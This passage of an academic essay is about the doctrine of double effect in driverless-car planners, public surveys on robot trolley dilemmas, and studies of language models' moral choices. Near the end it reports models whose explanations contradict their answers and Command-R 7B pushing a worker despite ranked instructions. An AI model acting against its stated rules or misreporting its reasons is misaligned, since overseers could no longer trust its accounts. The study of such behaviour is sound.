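A simple harm minimiser would calculate the expected harm of each available manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest total.

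A program for double effect could use the same predictions, but with several tests before the final choice:

1. List the available manoeuvres and predict their good and bad effects.
2. Reject any manoeuvre of a forbidden type.
3. Reject any manoeuvre that has a harm among its goals.
4. Delete the people whom the manoeuvre would harm and repeat the prediction. Reject the manoeuvre if its good effect disappears.
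5. Reject any manoeuvre whose good effects do not outweigh the foreseen harm by the required margin.
6. Choose the remaining option with the least foreseen harm.

Suppose that the deaths are certain, as in the original cases, that the list of forbidden acts includes neither leaving the road nor pushing vehicles, and that saving five lives while losing one meets the required margin.

| Test | Turning in Swerve | Pushing in Block |
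|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, compared with five otherwise | 1 | 1 |
| **Harm minimiser's choice** | **Turn** | **Push** |
| Is the act of a forbidden type? | No | No |
| Is a harm among the goals? | No | No |
| Do the five survive if the one is deleted? | Yes | No, so reject |
| Do the good effects outweigh the harm by enough? | Yes | Not reached |
| **Double effect's choice** | **Turn** | **Do not push** |

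The procedures have the same information about deaths and goals, and they part only at the deletion test.

In the last column, the program does not test the option of doing nothing in Block. If it did, it would find that saving one person is not a good enough reason to let five die, so it would reject both options and have nothing left to choose. The programmer therefore has to exempt doing nothing from the test when it merely allows a harm. But staying on course in Swerve must not be exempt, at least if Thomson is right that the car would be killing the five. So a program for double effect also has to distinguish doing from allowing, although the principle itself is about intended and foreseen harm.

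### A planner that distributes risk

Experimental driving software does not use either procedure in quite this form. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths at every time step, scores them and follows the best one until the next step.

For each path, the planner estimates each road user's risk, which is the expected harm to that person from a collision.

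A neural network predicts where other people will go and how uncertain the prediction is. The harm estimate, between 0 and 1, depends mainly on how suddenly a crash changes someone's speed. For two road users A and B, the change for A is

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner converts this into a probability of serious injury, using American crash data and separate calculations for protected and unprotected people. It also takes account of which part of a vehicle the collision would hit, but not of age or sex.

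Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong injury. But their scale uses the probability of any injury at or above a certain severity, which gives all such injuries the same weight, so they have still chosen how to compare the two.

The planner first looks for paths that keep everyone's risk below a maximum. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among acceptable paths, the planner weighs risk together with comfort and progress towards the destination. If no acceptable path exists, it considers only risk, using four terms:

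| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | The average risk to all road users |
| Equality | The average difference between any two people's risks |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable |
| Responsibility | A reduction in the weight of risks to people who helped to create the danger |

The planner adds the first three and subtracts the last. To assess responsibility, it works out where each road user could legally go, and a collision outside that area suggests someone broke the rules. It also assigns some responsibility to motor vehicles because their weight makes them dangerous. The subtraction never cancels all of a person's risk, so the planner always counts some of the risk to a careless pedestrian.

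These terms can make the planner disagree with a simple harm minimiser. In the uncertain version of Swerve, each of the five has a 0.3 chance of dying if the car stays, and the one has a 0.9 chance if it turns. Suppose that collisions are certain, that these figures can stand for harm, that nobody is to blame and that the three remaining terms have equal weight. Counting only the six people outside the car gives these scores:

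| Term | Stay | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Greatest harm | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.65 | 1.35 |

The planner would stay on course, although turning would cause fewer expected deaths. If everyone the car hit were certain to die, the totals would be about 2.17 for staying and 1.50 for turning, and the planner would turn.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but it exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car to much less. Harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, except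 that total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The evidence that the ethical planner protects vulnerable people therefore comes mainly from the risk estimates it was designed to reduce.

The simulations did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The paper leaves it to society to set the final weights and the maximum risk.

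### Risk from other people's positions

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate risk only from the driverless car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles are going, while the other driver is unaware of it. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the earlier planner does not account for how differently a collision would hurt each side. This second criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula gives very different figures for the cyclist and the car.

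Their own planner has three settings. The egoistic setting counts the driverless car's risk, the altruistic setting counts everyone else's, and the collective setting counts both equally. Each setting is also designed to keep the car close to its intended route and speed. The collective setting is close to a plain harm minimiser, leaving route and speed aside.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, including junctions, merging traffic and motorways. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, varying how uncertain other road users were about the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

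The altruistic setting gave the worst overall results. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. In one junction scenario, the egoistic car turned in front of approaching traffic, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let another vehicle pass. The collective car sometimes drove more assertively when other drivers could predict its movements well, and merged into a narrow gap it would otherwise have left alone.

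These results suggest that a car can make other people considerably safer with little loss to itself, but the simulations had important limits. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, because there are still no good models of what other drivers expect a car to do. The other vehicles also did not react to the car, so they could not brake if it pulled out in front of them.

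Neither planner has a term that represents an intention. Both have something like an aim, because they favour progress towards a destination, but neither records which effects help to achieve it. The responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner takes account of more than outcomes, but it concerns the conduct of the people at risk, not the car's aim.

Both planners would nevertheless leave the other car alone in Block. They calculate only the risks of collisions involving the driverless car, so the lorry's collision with the five people would not affect the scores. Pushing would endanger the occupant with no benefit that they count. If an engineer extended Geisslinger and colleagues' planner to include collisions between other road users, the scores would be the same as in Swerve with certain deaths, 2.17 for doing nothing and 1.50 for pushing, so the planner would push.

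A planner that could predict other people's reactions might also use danger as a means in ordinary traffic. For example, it might drive straight at a pedestrian because this would make her step back and save the car three seconds. A high enough weight on risk would make this less likely, but the planner would still count danger used to frighten her the same as unavoidable danger.

### The modeller's description

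Even with the conditions of double effect added, a planner's verdicts would depend on how someone describes the act. If its list of forbidden acts contains "pushing an occupied vehicle into danger", the program rejects the push in Block before it reaches the deletion test. If the list contains only "driving into pedestrians", the push passes the check against the list.

Describing the causes raises the same problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a different test for means in planning software that works through a list of actions. One effect is a means to another if an earlier action in the plan needs the first effect and a later action produces the second. But the plan in Block may contain only one action, "push the car", which stops the lorry and kills the occupant. Since there is no later action, the program would not count her death as a means and would allow the push.

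Their deletion test has trouble with Foot's cavers, who want to blow up the fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. If the program deletes every statement about him, nothing blocks the exit and the others walk out safely. His death therefore does not count as a means, and the program could approve the dynamite unless explosions are on the forbidden list. Rewording the model could reverse the verdict. If the programmer had stated separately that "the exit is blocked," without mentioning the man, the cavers would still have needed the explosion, and deleting him from the explosion would have left them trapped, so his death would have counted as a means.

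A harm minimiser also depends on how someone describes the situation, since that person has to decide which outcomes to include. Dividing one event into several can change a verdict under double effect, but it does not change the total harm that the minimiser calculates, provided the probabilities stay consistent and no harm counts twice.

As a partial answer, Kim and colleagues would write ethical principles in logic and use them to derive factual tests for each rule a machine follows. Learned software would then judge whether the tests are met. For instance, if a rule tells a car to push vehicles in front of runaway lorries, a ban on using people as barriers might produce the test "nobody is in the vehicle", which the car's sensors could check. This keeps learned software from deciding what is right, but somebody still has to write the rule in enough detail for the test to apply. Regulators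 could at least require every manufacturer to use the same descriptions.

### A consequentialist scale inside double effect

A second difficulty is that the condition about proportionate reason seems to bring back the harm scale that critics of consequentialism wanted to avoid. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord subtract bad effects from good ones, which assumes that someone has measured both on one scale. Moschella denies that goods like life and friendship have a common unit, and so could not accept subtraction as a general method.

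Their fixed threshold also fits the traditional condition badly. With a threshold of 0.5, killing one person to save two passes with a net gain of one life, and so does killing 1,000 to save 1,001. A programmer could instead require a ratio, such as two lives saved for each one lost, but neither version would reflect the Salmanticenses' view that an agent needs a stronger reason when the harm is more closely connected to the act.

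A defender can reply that the scale has a more limited role here than in consequentialism. It can rule out an act that does too little good, but it cannot justify an act that uses someone's death as a means, however much good would result. The reply holds for Block, but in everyday driving the other tests will seldom rule anything out, as with the three ways to pass a cyclist. Nearly all decisions will then depend on the scale, and the car will behave much like a harm minimiser with a safety margin.

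Programmers could get similar verdicts on both cases from a simple ranking of rules. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that make a series of decisions, includes a ranking that puts avoiding "personal" harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed. If pushing the occupied car counts as personal harm and failing to stop the lorry does not, the agent will not push. In Swerve, if hitting people in either direction counts as personal harm, the agent cannot avoid personal harm and will minimise the number of people harmed. This approach requires a definition of "personal" but no test of whether the harm is a means to an end.

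### A separate module for moral limits

Systems that learn to drive from examples or simulated practice are the hardest to check, because they may turn sensor readings into steering commands without producing a list of goals and steps that an engineer could inspect. Engineers could use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition of intention to record a system's aims if they knew its causal model and values, but a learned policy does not come with either.

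Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, presented at a conference in 2026, argue that engineers should stop putting everything into one policy, which creates what they call the "flattening problem". When one neural network decides both what is useful and what is permissible, nobody can see why it chose an action, challenge its moral assumptions or test them separately. They propose an architecture called GRACE, with three parts:

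- A moral module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
- A decision-making module, which can be a neural network or almost anything else, proposes an action that will achieve the system's goals.
- A guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it does not belong to a permissible type.

The moral module works with reasons that can outweigh one another. In the main example, an AI therapy assistant has a rule to protect private information, including a patient's location. When a patient reveals a plan to hurt themselves, that rule prevents the assistant from getting help. A human adviser then tells the assistant that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a rule that takes priority over privacy. If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, and no rule ranks that request against the duty to report, the decision-making module chooses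 between them.

A similar system could produce the verdicts of double effect in driving. In Swerve, the moral module would contain reasons against hitting the people on the crossing and against hitting the person beside the road, and neither would take priority. It would therefore leave the choice to a harm-minimising planner, which would turn. In Block, a rule against driving occupied vehicles into danger would take priority over the reason to save the five, so the guard would stop the push. The planner could be a black box, because the guard would check its proposals and would not need information about its intentions.

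GRACE has not yet been tested in this way. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, but they are still developing the full system and have yet to measure how reliable it is or how much it slows an agent down. Using the guard in a car would be particularly difficult. A planner that chooses a new path at every time step would propose pushing another car only as a series of small changes, such as a slight turn, then a little more speed, then another slight turn, each harmless by itself. The guard would have to recognise that these changes add up to a push while there was still time to brake.

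## What people and language models judge

The guard in GRACE can enforce only the rules someone gives it, and one way to choose those rules is to ask the public. Surveys and experiments can show which reasoning people use and which machines they will accept, but not which reasoning is right. For example, if 70 per cent of people would turn the trolley in Bystander at the Switch, an absolutist who would leave it alone is in the minority but not necessarily wrong.

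Both sides can still use this evidence. Consequentialists need to know which cars people will buy, and defenders of double effect who rely on the contrast between turning the trolley and pushing the man need to know why people judge the two differently.

### Surveys about driverless cars

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six surveys of Americans in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*. In one of them, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people generally preferred not to ride in such a car themselves, and they said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the law required it to make this sacrifice.

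Consequentialists and defenders of double effect can both approve of steering into a wall to save ten pedestrians, so these results do not distinguish the two views. The swerve would save the pedestrians even if the car were empty, so the passenger's death is a side effect, and saving ten lives is a serious reason to accept it. The surveys show a gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves, so a designer who counts lives might end up selling cars that protect their owners.

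The Moral Machine website showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes. The possible victims were passengers or pedestrians, some of them crossing illegally, and varied in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. By 2018 the researchers had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though German law would not let a car act on the last of these. John Harris and others reject the project's premise.

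In nearly all of these cases, the people who die are just in the car's path. Even when passengers die because the car hits a barrier, their deaths don't help stop it. By Thomson's vanishing test the deaths are side effects, so a consequentialist and a defender of double effect could both save the larger group every time. The 40 million decisions therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people think intended harm is worse than harm that is only foreseen.

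### Robots at the switch

Psychologists have also studied whether people hold robots to the same standards as humans. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people. In the story they used, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. A human or a robot at a switch can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner.

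Malle and Scheutz used the same dilemma in three later studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, but blamed a human more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

The difference in how people blame humans and robots has held up better than the difference in what they expect of them. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites thirteen studies, published by Malle and others in 2025, in which people applied similar norms to humans and robots but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

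The mine train is a side-effect case, because diverting it saves the four whether or not anyone is on the side rail. According to Chen and Xie, people tend to expect the same of humans and robots in such cases, but not when the rescue requires using the victim. They cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice someone as a means than thought a human should.

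If Chu and Liu are right, people apply something like double effect less strictly to machines, and might tolerate a push in Block from a driverless car that they would condemn in a human driver. They may think a machine has no intentions to object to, or they may just expect machines to calculate. Either explanation would produce the same answers. Most people still might not approve of the push, since a robot could get more support than a human and still get less than half.

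People do not always want robots to save the larger number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who were to blame for it. A car that counted only deaths would rescue the two. The result suggests the public would want to know whether the five people in Swerve had run onto the crossing against a red light.

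People do not always blame machines differently from humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. When two agents were involved, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. This gives a manufacturer a motive to describe its car as making its own decisions.

### A reminder of the engineers

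The mine story gives the robot no history. Chen and Xie tested whether reminding people that somebody must have programmed it changes their judgements. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly matching the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each of them one of four versions of the story.

In one version a repairman stands at the switch, and in the other three it is an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". Of the three robot groups, one judged the robot without learning anything about its origins. Another read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and also judged it. The third read about the engineers and judged them instead, saying whether it was permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

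| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, origins not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

(For the engineers, the questions were about programming the robot to divert the train.)

With about 250 people in each group, a gap of nine percentage points is about 23 people, so it could be due to chance in who ended up in which group. Researchers usually check this with a p-value, the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, they want it to be below 0.05.

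On permissibility, judgments of the programmed robot differ significantly at the 0.05 level from those of both the repairman (p = 0.027) and the robot without a history (p = 0.029). The same comparisons are borderline for the engineers (p = 0.050 and p = 0.053). On what the agent should do, the clearest differences are from the robot without a history. Support is 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.001). Compared with the repairman, support is only 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.233) and 7.8 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.058). The repairman and the robot without a history do not differ clearly on either question.

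Each question involves five of these comparisons, so a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Only the gaps of 10.4 and 13.4 points would still be significant. So there is fairly good evidence that people become less willing to have a robot divert the train once they hear about the robot's engineers, but only weak evidence that they hold engineers to a stricter standard than a repairman.

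Chen and Xie describe the shift as one towards deontological judgment, meaning that people rely more on rules and less on outcomes. It is not a shift towards double effect, because most defenders of double effect would divert the train, since the miner's death is a side effect of saving four people. Someone who refuses is closer to the absolutists who would never turn a trolley, or to people who think that killing one is worse than letting four die.

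Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations. It labelled 72.7 per cent of explanations utilitarian for the robot without a history and 60.6 per cent for the engineers, while the share labelled deontological was 17.3 per cent for that robot and 26.7 per cent for the engineers. One common objection was that diverting the train is active killing, whereas leaving it alone only allows a crash. This objection came from 14.2 per cent of people judging the repairman, 12.0 per cent of those judging the engineers and 7.2 per cent in each of the groups judging a robot.

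That looks like the distinction between doing and allowing harm. But Chen and Xie define this type of objection as treating the diversion of the train as "intentional killing", so their classification combines the two distinctions that philosophers try to keep separate. They present their whole analysis of the explanations as exploratory.

Eighty-nine people said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway, which seems contradictory. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic choice the duty to save lives may outweigh the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. Another possibility is that some people took "permissible" to mean allowed by the law or the company. If many did, the permissibility figures don't bear on the question that Foot and Thomson debated.

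Chen and Xie offer two explanations for why the engineers would matter. One is that engineers who program a robot to sacrifice one person for four turn a terrible exception into a standing rule. The other is that people may object to giving such a decision to a machine at all, whatever it then does. Some of the written answers fit the second explanation: the complaint that robots lack moral agency rose from 7.6 per cent to 12.4 per cent when the story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot. The story did not specify whether they had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. People might be more forgiving of engineers who never planned the manoeuvre. Defenders of double effect worried about the same excuse when a car learned to push by itself.

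### Whose standard should a machine meet?

Chen and Xie distinguish three standards a machine could follow: what people think a human should do in its place, what people think a machine should do, and what people think engineers should make a machine do. Chen and Xie argue that because these judgments can differ, choosing a standard is a moral decision, not a technical one.

For the mine train, however, a majority of every group favoured diverting the train, so a company that followed the majority would program the robot to divert it whichever of the three standards it used. The choice of standard can change what a machine does only when opinion is more evenly divided. Suppose 55 per cent of people thought a driverless car should push in Block, but support was again 13 points lower when they judged the engineers. A majority would then support the car pushing, but a majority would also oppose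 programming it to push.

A company in that position has a practical reason to use the standard for engineers. After a fatal crash, journalists and lawyers will ask who wrote the software, and the public will judge the car as something that people made. If the company had surveyed people using stories about a robot of unknown origin, it would have overestimated its support.

People's impression of a machine could also affect what they accept from it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people who read that an AI system had become much more intelligent also rated it as more moral, although they had read nothing about its morals. A company might win approval for a questionable rule by advertising its cars' intelligence.

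These judgments don't settle what the engineers should do. A consequentialist would weigh public disapproval along with the policy's other effects. A defender of double effect has no reason to change her verdict on Swerve because people dislike the idea of planning it. She could agree with the participants and Woollard that programming a machine to kill is a different act from killing, and still think both are permissible here.

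The figures may not apply to Swerve. If the robot at the switch did nothing, it would only let the four miners die, whereas on Thomson's view a driverless car that stays on course kills the five people on the crossing. People who object to active killing should therefore find swerving easier to accept than diverting the mine train, because the car kills someone either way.

### Models that pull the lever but do not push

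Researchers have put similar questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these programs for moral advice, and the American armed forces use one to help rank targets. The programs learned from a large amount of human writing, so their answers may reflect how people usually talk about moral dilemmas.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used five classic dilemmas, including the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 27 cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether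 models could follow moral rules in a stated order of priority.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Medium 3.1, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro |
| Samway and colleagues | Many models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1 |
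| Ding and colleagues | o3, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and Grok-3 Mini, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen 3 (some in two modes) |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3n E4B, Mistral Small 24B, Mistral Nemo, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B, Command-R 7B |

Developers have since released newer models than most of these, and Singh and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized ones. The results describe the versions tested, and newer ones may answer differently.

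In the best-known trolley cases, the models mostly gave the same answers as people. Seven of the eight models that Neuman and colleagues tested would pull the lever to save five people, killing one, and Mistral's declined to choose. Six would not push the man off the footbridge. Mistral's model declined again, and only Gemini would push, giving the reason that the numbers were the same. In the study by Ding and colleagues, every model pulled the lever in the standard case, and 73 per cent of the votes in the online game were for pulling it. All ten models in CORDA pulled it in more than 90 per cent of runs, but when they had to push someone instead, nine did nothing in more than half of runs.

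The models seem more likely than people to sacrifice whoever is at the lever. When pulling it would save the five but kill the person pulling it, every model that Ding and colleagues tested chose to pull, compared with only 38 per cent of the game's players. Elsewhere the paper puts public support for self-sacrifice at 82 per cent, which does not match its own table of votes. A program has no life to lose, so its choice of self-sacrifice may be a poor guide to what it would decide for a passenger.

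Some models also made choices that German law would forbid a self-driving car to make. Neuman and colleagues asked models which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat that could hold only eight. Four models left out an artist and three left out an elderly grandmother, mostly because they expected those people to be less useful, while Claude left out an able-bodied sailor.

### Ranked rules

CORDA tests whether an instruction can override the models' default answers. It uses 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and violence between people. Each model answers first without guidance and then with a ranked list of moral rules.

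Singh and colleagues use four ranked lists of rules, a method from the MoralityGym benchmark. Utility puts minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Dual-Process adds a prohibition on direct physical harm, which for humans ranks above minimising the number harmed. The other two lists are the same but add a rule about the agent protecting itself.

A model gets a score between 0 and 1 for each rule, and its overall score is a weighted average:

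M = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each rule weighs more than all the rules below it combined. In the simplest setting, the weights are 4, 2 and 1 for three rules, and 2 and 1 for two. Suppose that each rule is either kept or broken, and that a model always refuses to push the man off the footbridge. Under Dual-Process, it keeps the rule against direct physical harm and breaks the rule about minimising the number harmed, so it scores 2/3. A model that always pushes scores 1/3.

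Without guidance, nine of the ten models scored highest on Dual-Process, while Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on Utility. Singh and colleagues conclude that most models put avoiding direct harm before reducing total harm. But this relies on comparing scores from different lists, and they warn that such scores are not comparable because some lists are easier to satisfy. The difference between the lever and push cases is better evidence for their conclusion.

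Instructions improved every model's score slightly, with average gains ranging from 0.013 to 0.050. Even under the Utility instruction to minimise the number of people harmed, most models would not push the man, throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a healthy patient for his organs. Depending on the model, 14.0 to 27.4 per cent of choices were wrong according to the ranked list both before and after the model received it.

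A consequentialist using one of these models to check a car's decisions therefore could not rely on just telling it to minimise harm. The models' answers fit a ban on pushing better, but partly because CORDA counts a refusal to answer as a decision to do nothing. GPT-OSS 20B refused 19.0 per cent of the time. In the footbridge case, a refusal to discuss killing gets the same score as a reasoned answer against pushing.

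Singh and colleagues suspect that safety training, which rewards models for avoiding harmful answers, makes them less likely to act. That may be true of pushing people, but Samway and colleagues found something different when a car must hit one of two groups. All four models they tested became more likely to save the larger group after training on human preferences. Tülu 3 70B, for example, moved from 0.80 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Both could be true if training teaches models to avoid violent acts and also to give more weight to saving more lives.

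### Means, physical force and familiar wording

It is tempting to see the difference between the lever and the push as evidence that language models have learned double effect. But the footbridge case differs from the lever case in at least two ways, because the agent uses the man's body and also uses physical force on him. A proper test needs four cases:

| | The agent uses a switch | The agent uses physical force |
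|---|---|---|
| **The death is a side effect** | Pulling the lever | Knocking someone off a footbridge while running to a switch |
| **The victim's body is the means** | Dropping the man through a trapdoor | Pushing the man off the footbridge |

Neuman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both report a contrast between the top left and the bottom right. We would expect that contrast whether the models rejected actions only for using people as a means or only for shoving them. Greene found that most people accept the trapdoor, which shows that physical force matters a great deal in human judgments. We can't assume it matters less in the judgments of models trained on human writing.

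The other cases in CORDA don't resolve this. Killing a patient for his organs combines use as a means with physical violence, as the push does. The lifeboat case is more informative because the other passengers have no use for the man they throw overboard and would be just as safe if he vanished. The models still refused, which is hard to explain as an objection to using someone's body. A defender of double effect could reply that getting rid of the man is itself the means, as getting rid of the cargo was for the captain in the storm. That reply raises the problem of closeness, which makes the case a poor test of whether the models follow the principle.

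Samway and colleagues modelled their driverless-car dilemmas on the Moral Machine. These dilemmas avoid physical force, but all the deaths in them are side effects, and none is a means of saving others. In the cases that Ding and colleagues used, the choice is always whether to pull a lever. In the standard versions, the one person happens to be on the other track, so that death is a side effect too.

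A further problem is that a model could give the usual verdict on the lever and footbridge cases by repeating it from its training data. Philosophers have discussed both cases in print for half a century, and Neuman and colleagues report that the models readily recognised the famous dilemmas and named the theories associated with them. Samway and colleagues varied the people involved hundreds of times, and Singh and colleagues added new dilemmas, but their clearest contrasts still involve the familiar trolley, lifeboat and transplant surgeon.

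Researchers could run a cleaner test by pairing Block with a version in which the other car, even empty, is heavy enough to stop the lorry. The driverless car would make the same push and the same person would die, but her death would be a side effect. Consequentialists and people who object only to physical force should give the same answer in both versions, but a defender of double effect has a reason to treat them differently. Researchers could reword the crash description each time so that no model could recognise it, and could give the same pair of cases to human participants. None of the four studies reports such a comparison.

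### Stated reasons and actual choices

Neuman and colleagues asked the models for the reasons behind their answers. Claude's reason for not pushing was that it would use a person as an instrument, which is close to double effect. The reason from GPT-5 and Perplexity's model was that pushing would be intentional killing. Meta's model gave the reason that one should not actively kill, although it had just chosen to pull a lever that kills someone. A person who knew only that reason would have predicted the wrong answer to the lever case.

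Ding and colleagues looked for contradictions within single answers from language models. They asked for a yes or no and an explanation, and repeated each case under ten instructions, most of which prescribed a moral outlook. The explanation conflicted with the answer 8 per cent of the time when the instruction specified no outlook, 5 per cent when it was utilitarian and 14 per cent when it was deontological. In many of those conflicts, the explanation included a rule against harming the innocent, but the answer was to harm someone because the stakes were high.

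Samway and colleagues had some models reason before choosing, then had the same models choose before explaining, to see whether the order affected their reasons. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist and half deontological. About 62 per cent of the reasons given after a choice were consequentialist, compared with about 53 per cent of those given before. Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before a choice tends to favour deontological reasons, but on average the split was close to even.

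On the scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models also averaged higher when they reasoned first (0.79) than when they chose first (0.64). Reasoning first therefore led to more consequentialist choices, even though the reasoning used slightly less consequentialist language than reasoning given after the choice. One explanation is that this classification counts "egalitarianism" as a deontological reason, and the models that mentioned it most also tended to save the larger group. This fits with consequentialism, which also holds that every life counts equally. None of the 16 types concerns intention or the use of a person as a means, so the results can't show whether a model reasoned as Aquinas did.

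The reasons that models gave before choosing were better than the reasons they gave afterwards at predicting how often they saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful to how a model decides. But the correlation is between models, so it shows that models which often mention the number of lives also tend to save more of them. It does not show that the reason in any particular answer produced that choice.

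In CORDA, Singh and colleagues described a fire in a tall building, where Command-R 7B could save four prototype robots by pushing a maintenance worker off a ledge. Its instructions ranked preventing harm to humans above preventing harm to robots. The model agreed that human safety came first but still pushed the worker, explaining that the robots could help with future rescues. A model's stated reasons therefore guarantee little about what it will choose. A better way to test whether a model objects to using people is to change the case and see whether the answer changes, as Ward and colleagues do in their test for intention.
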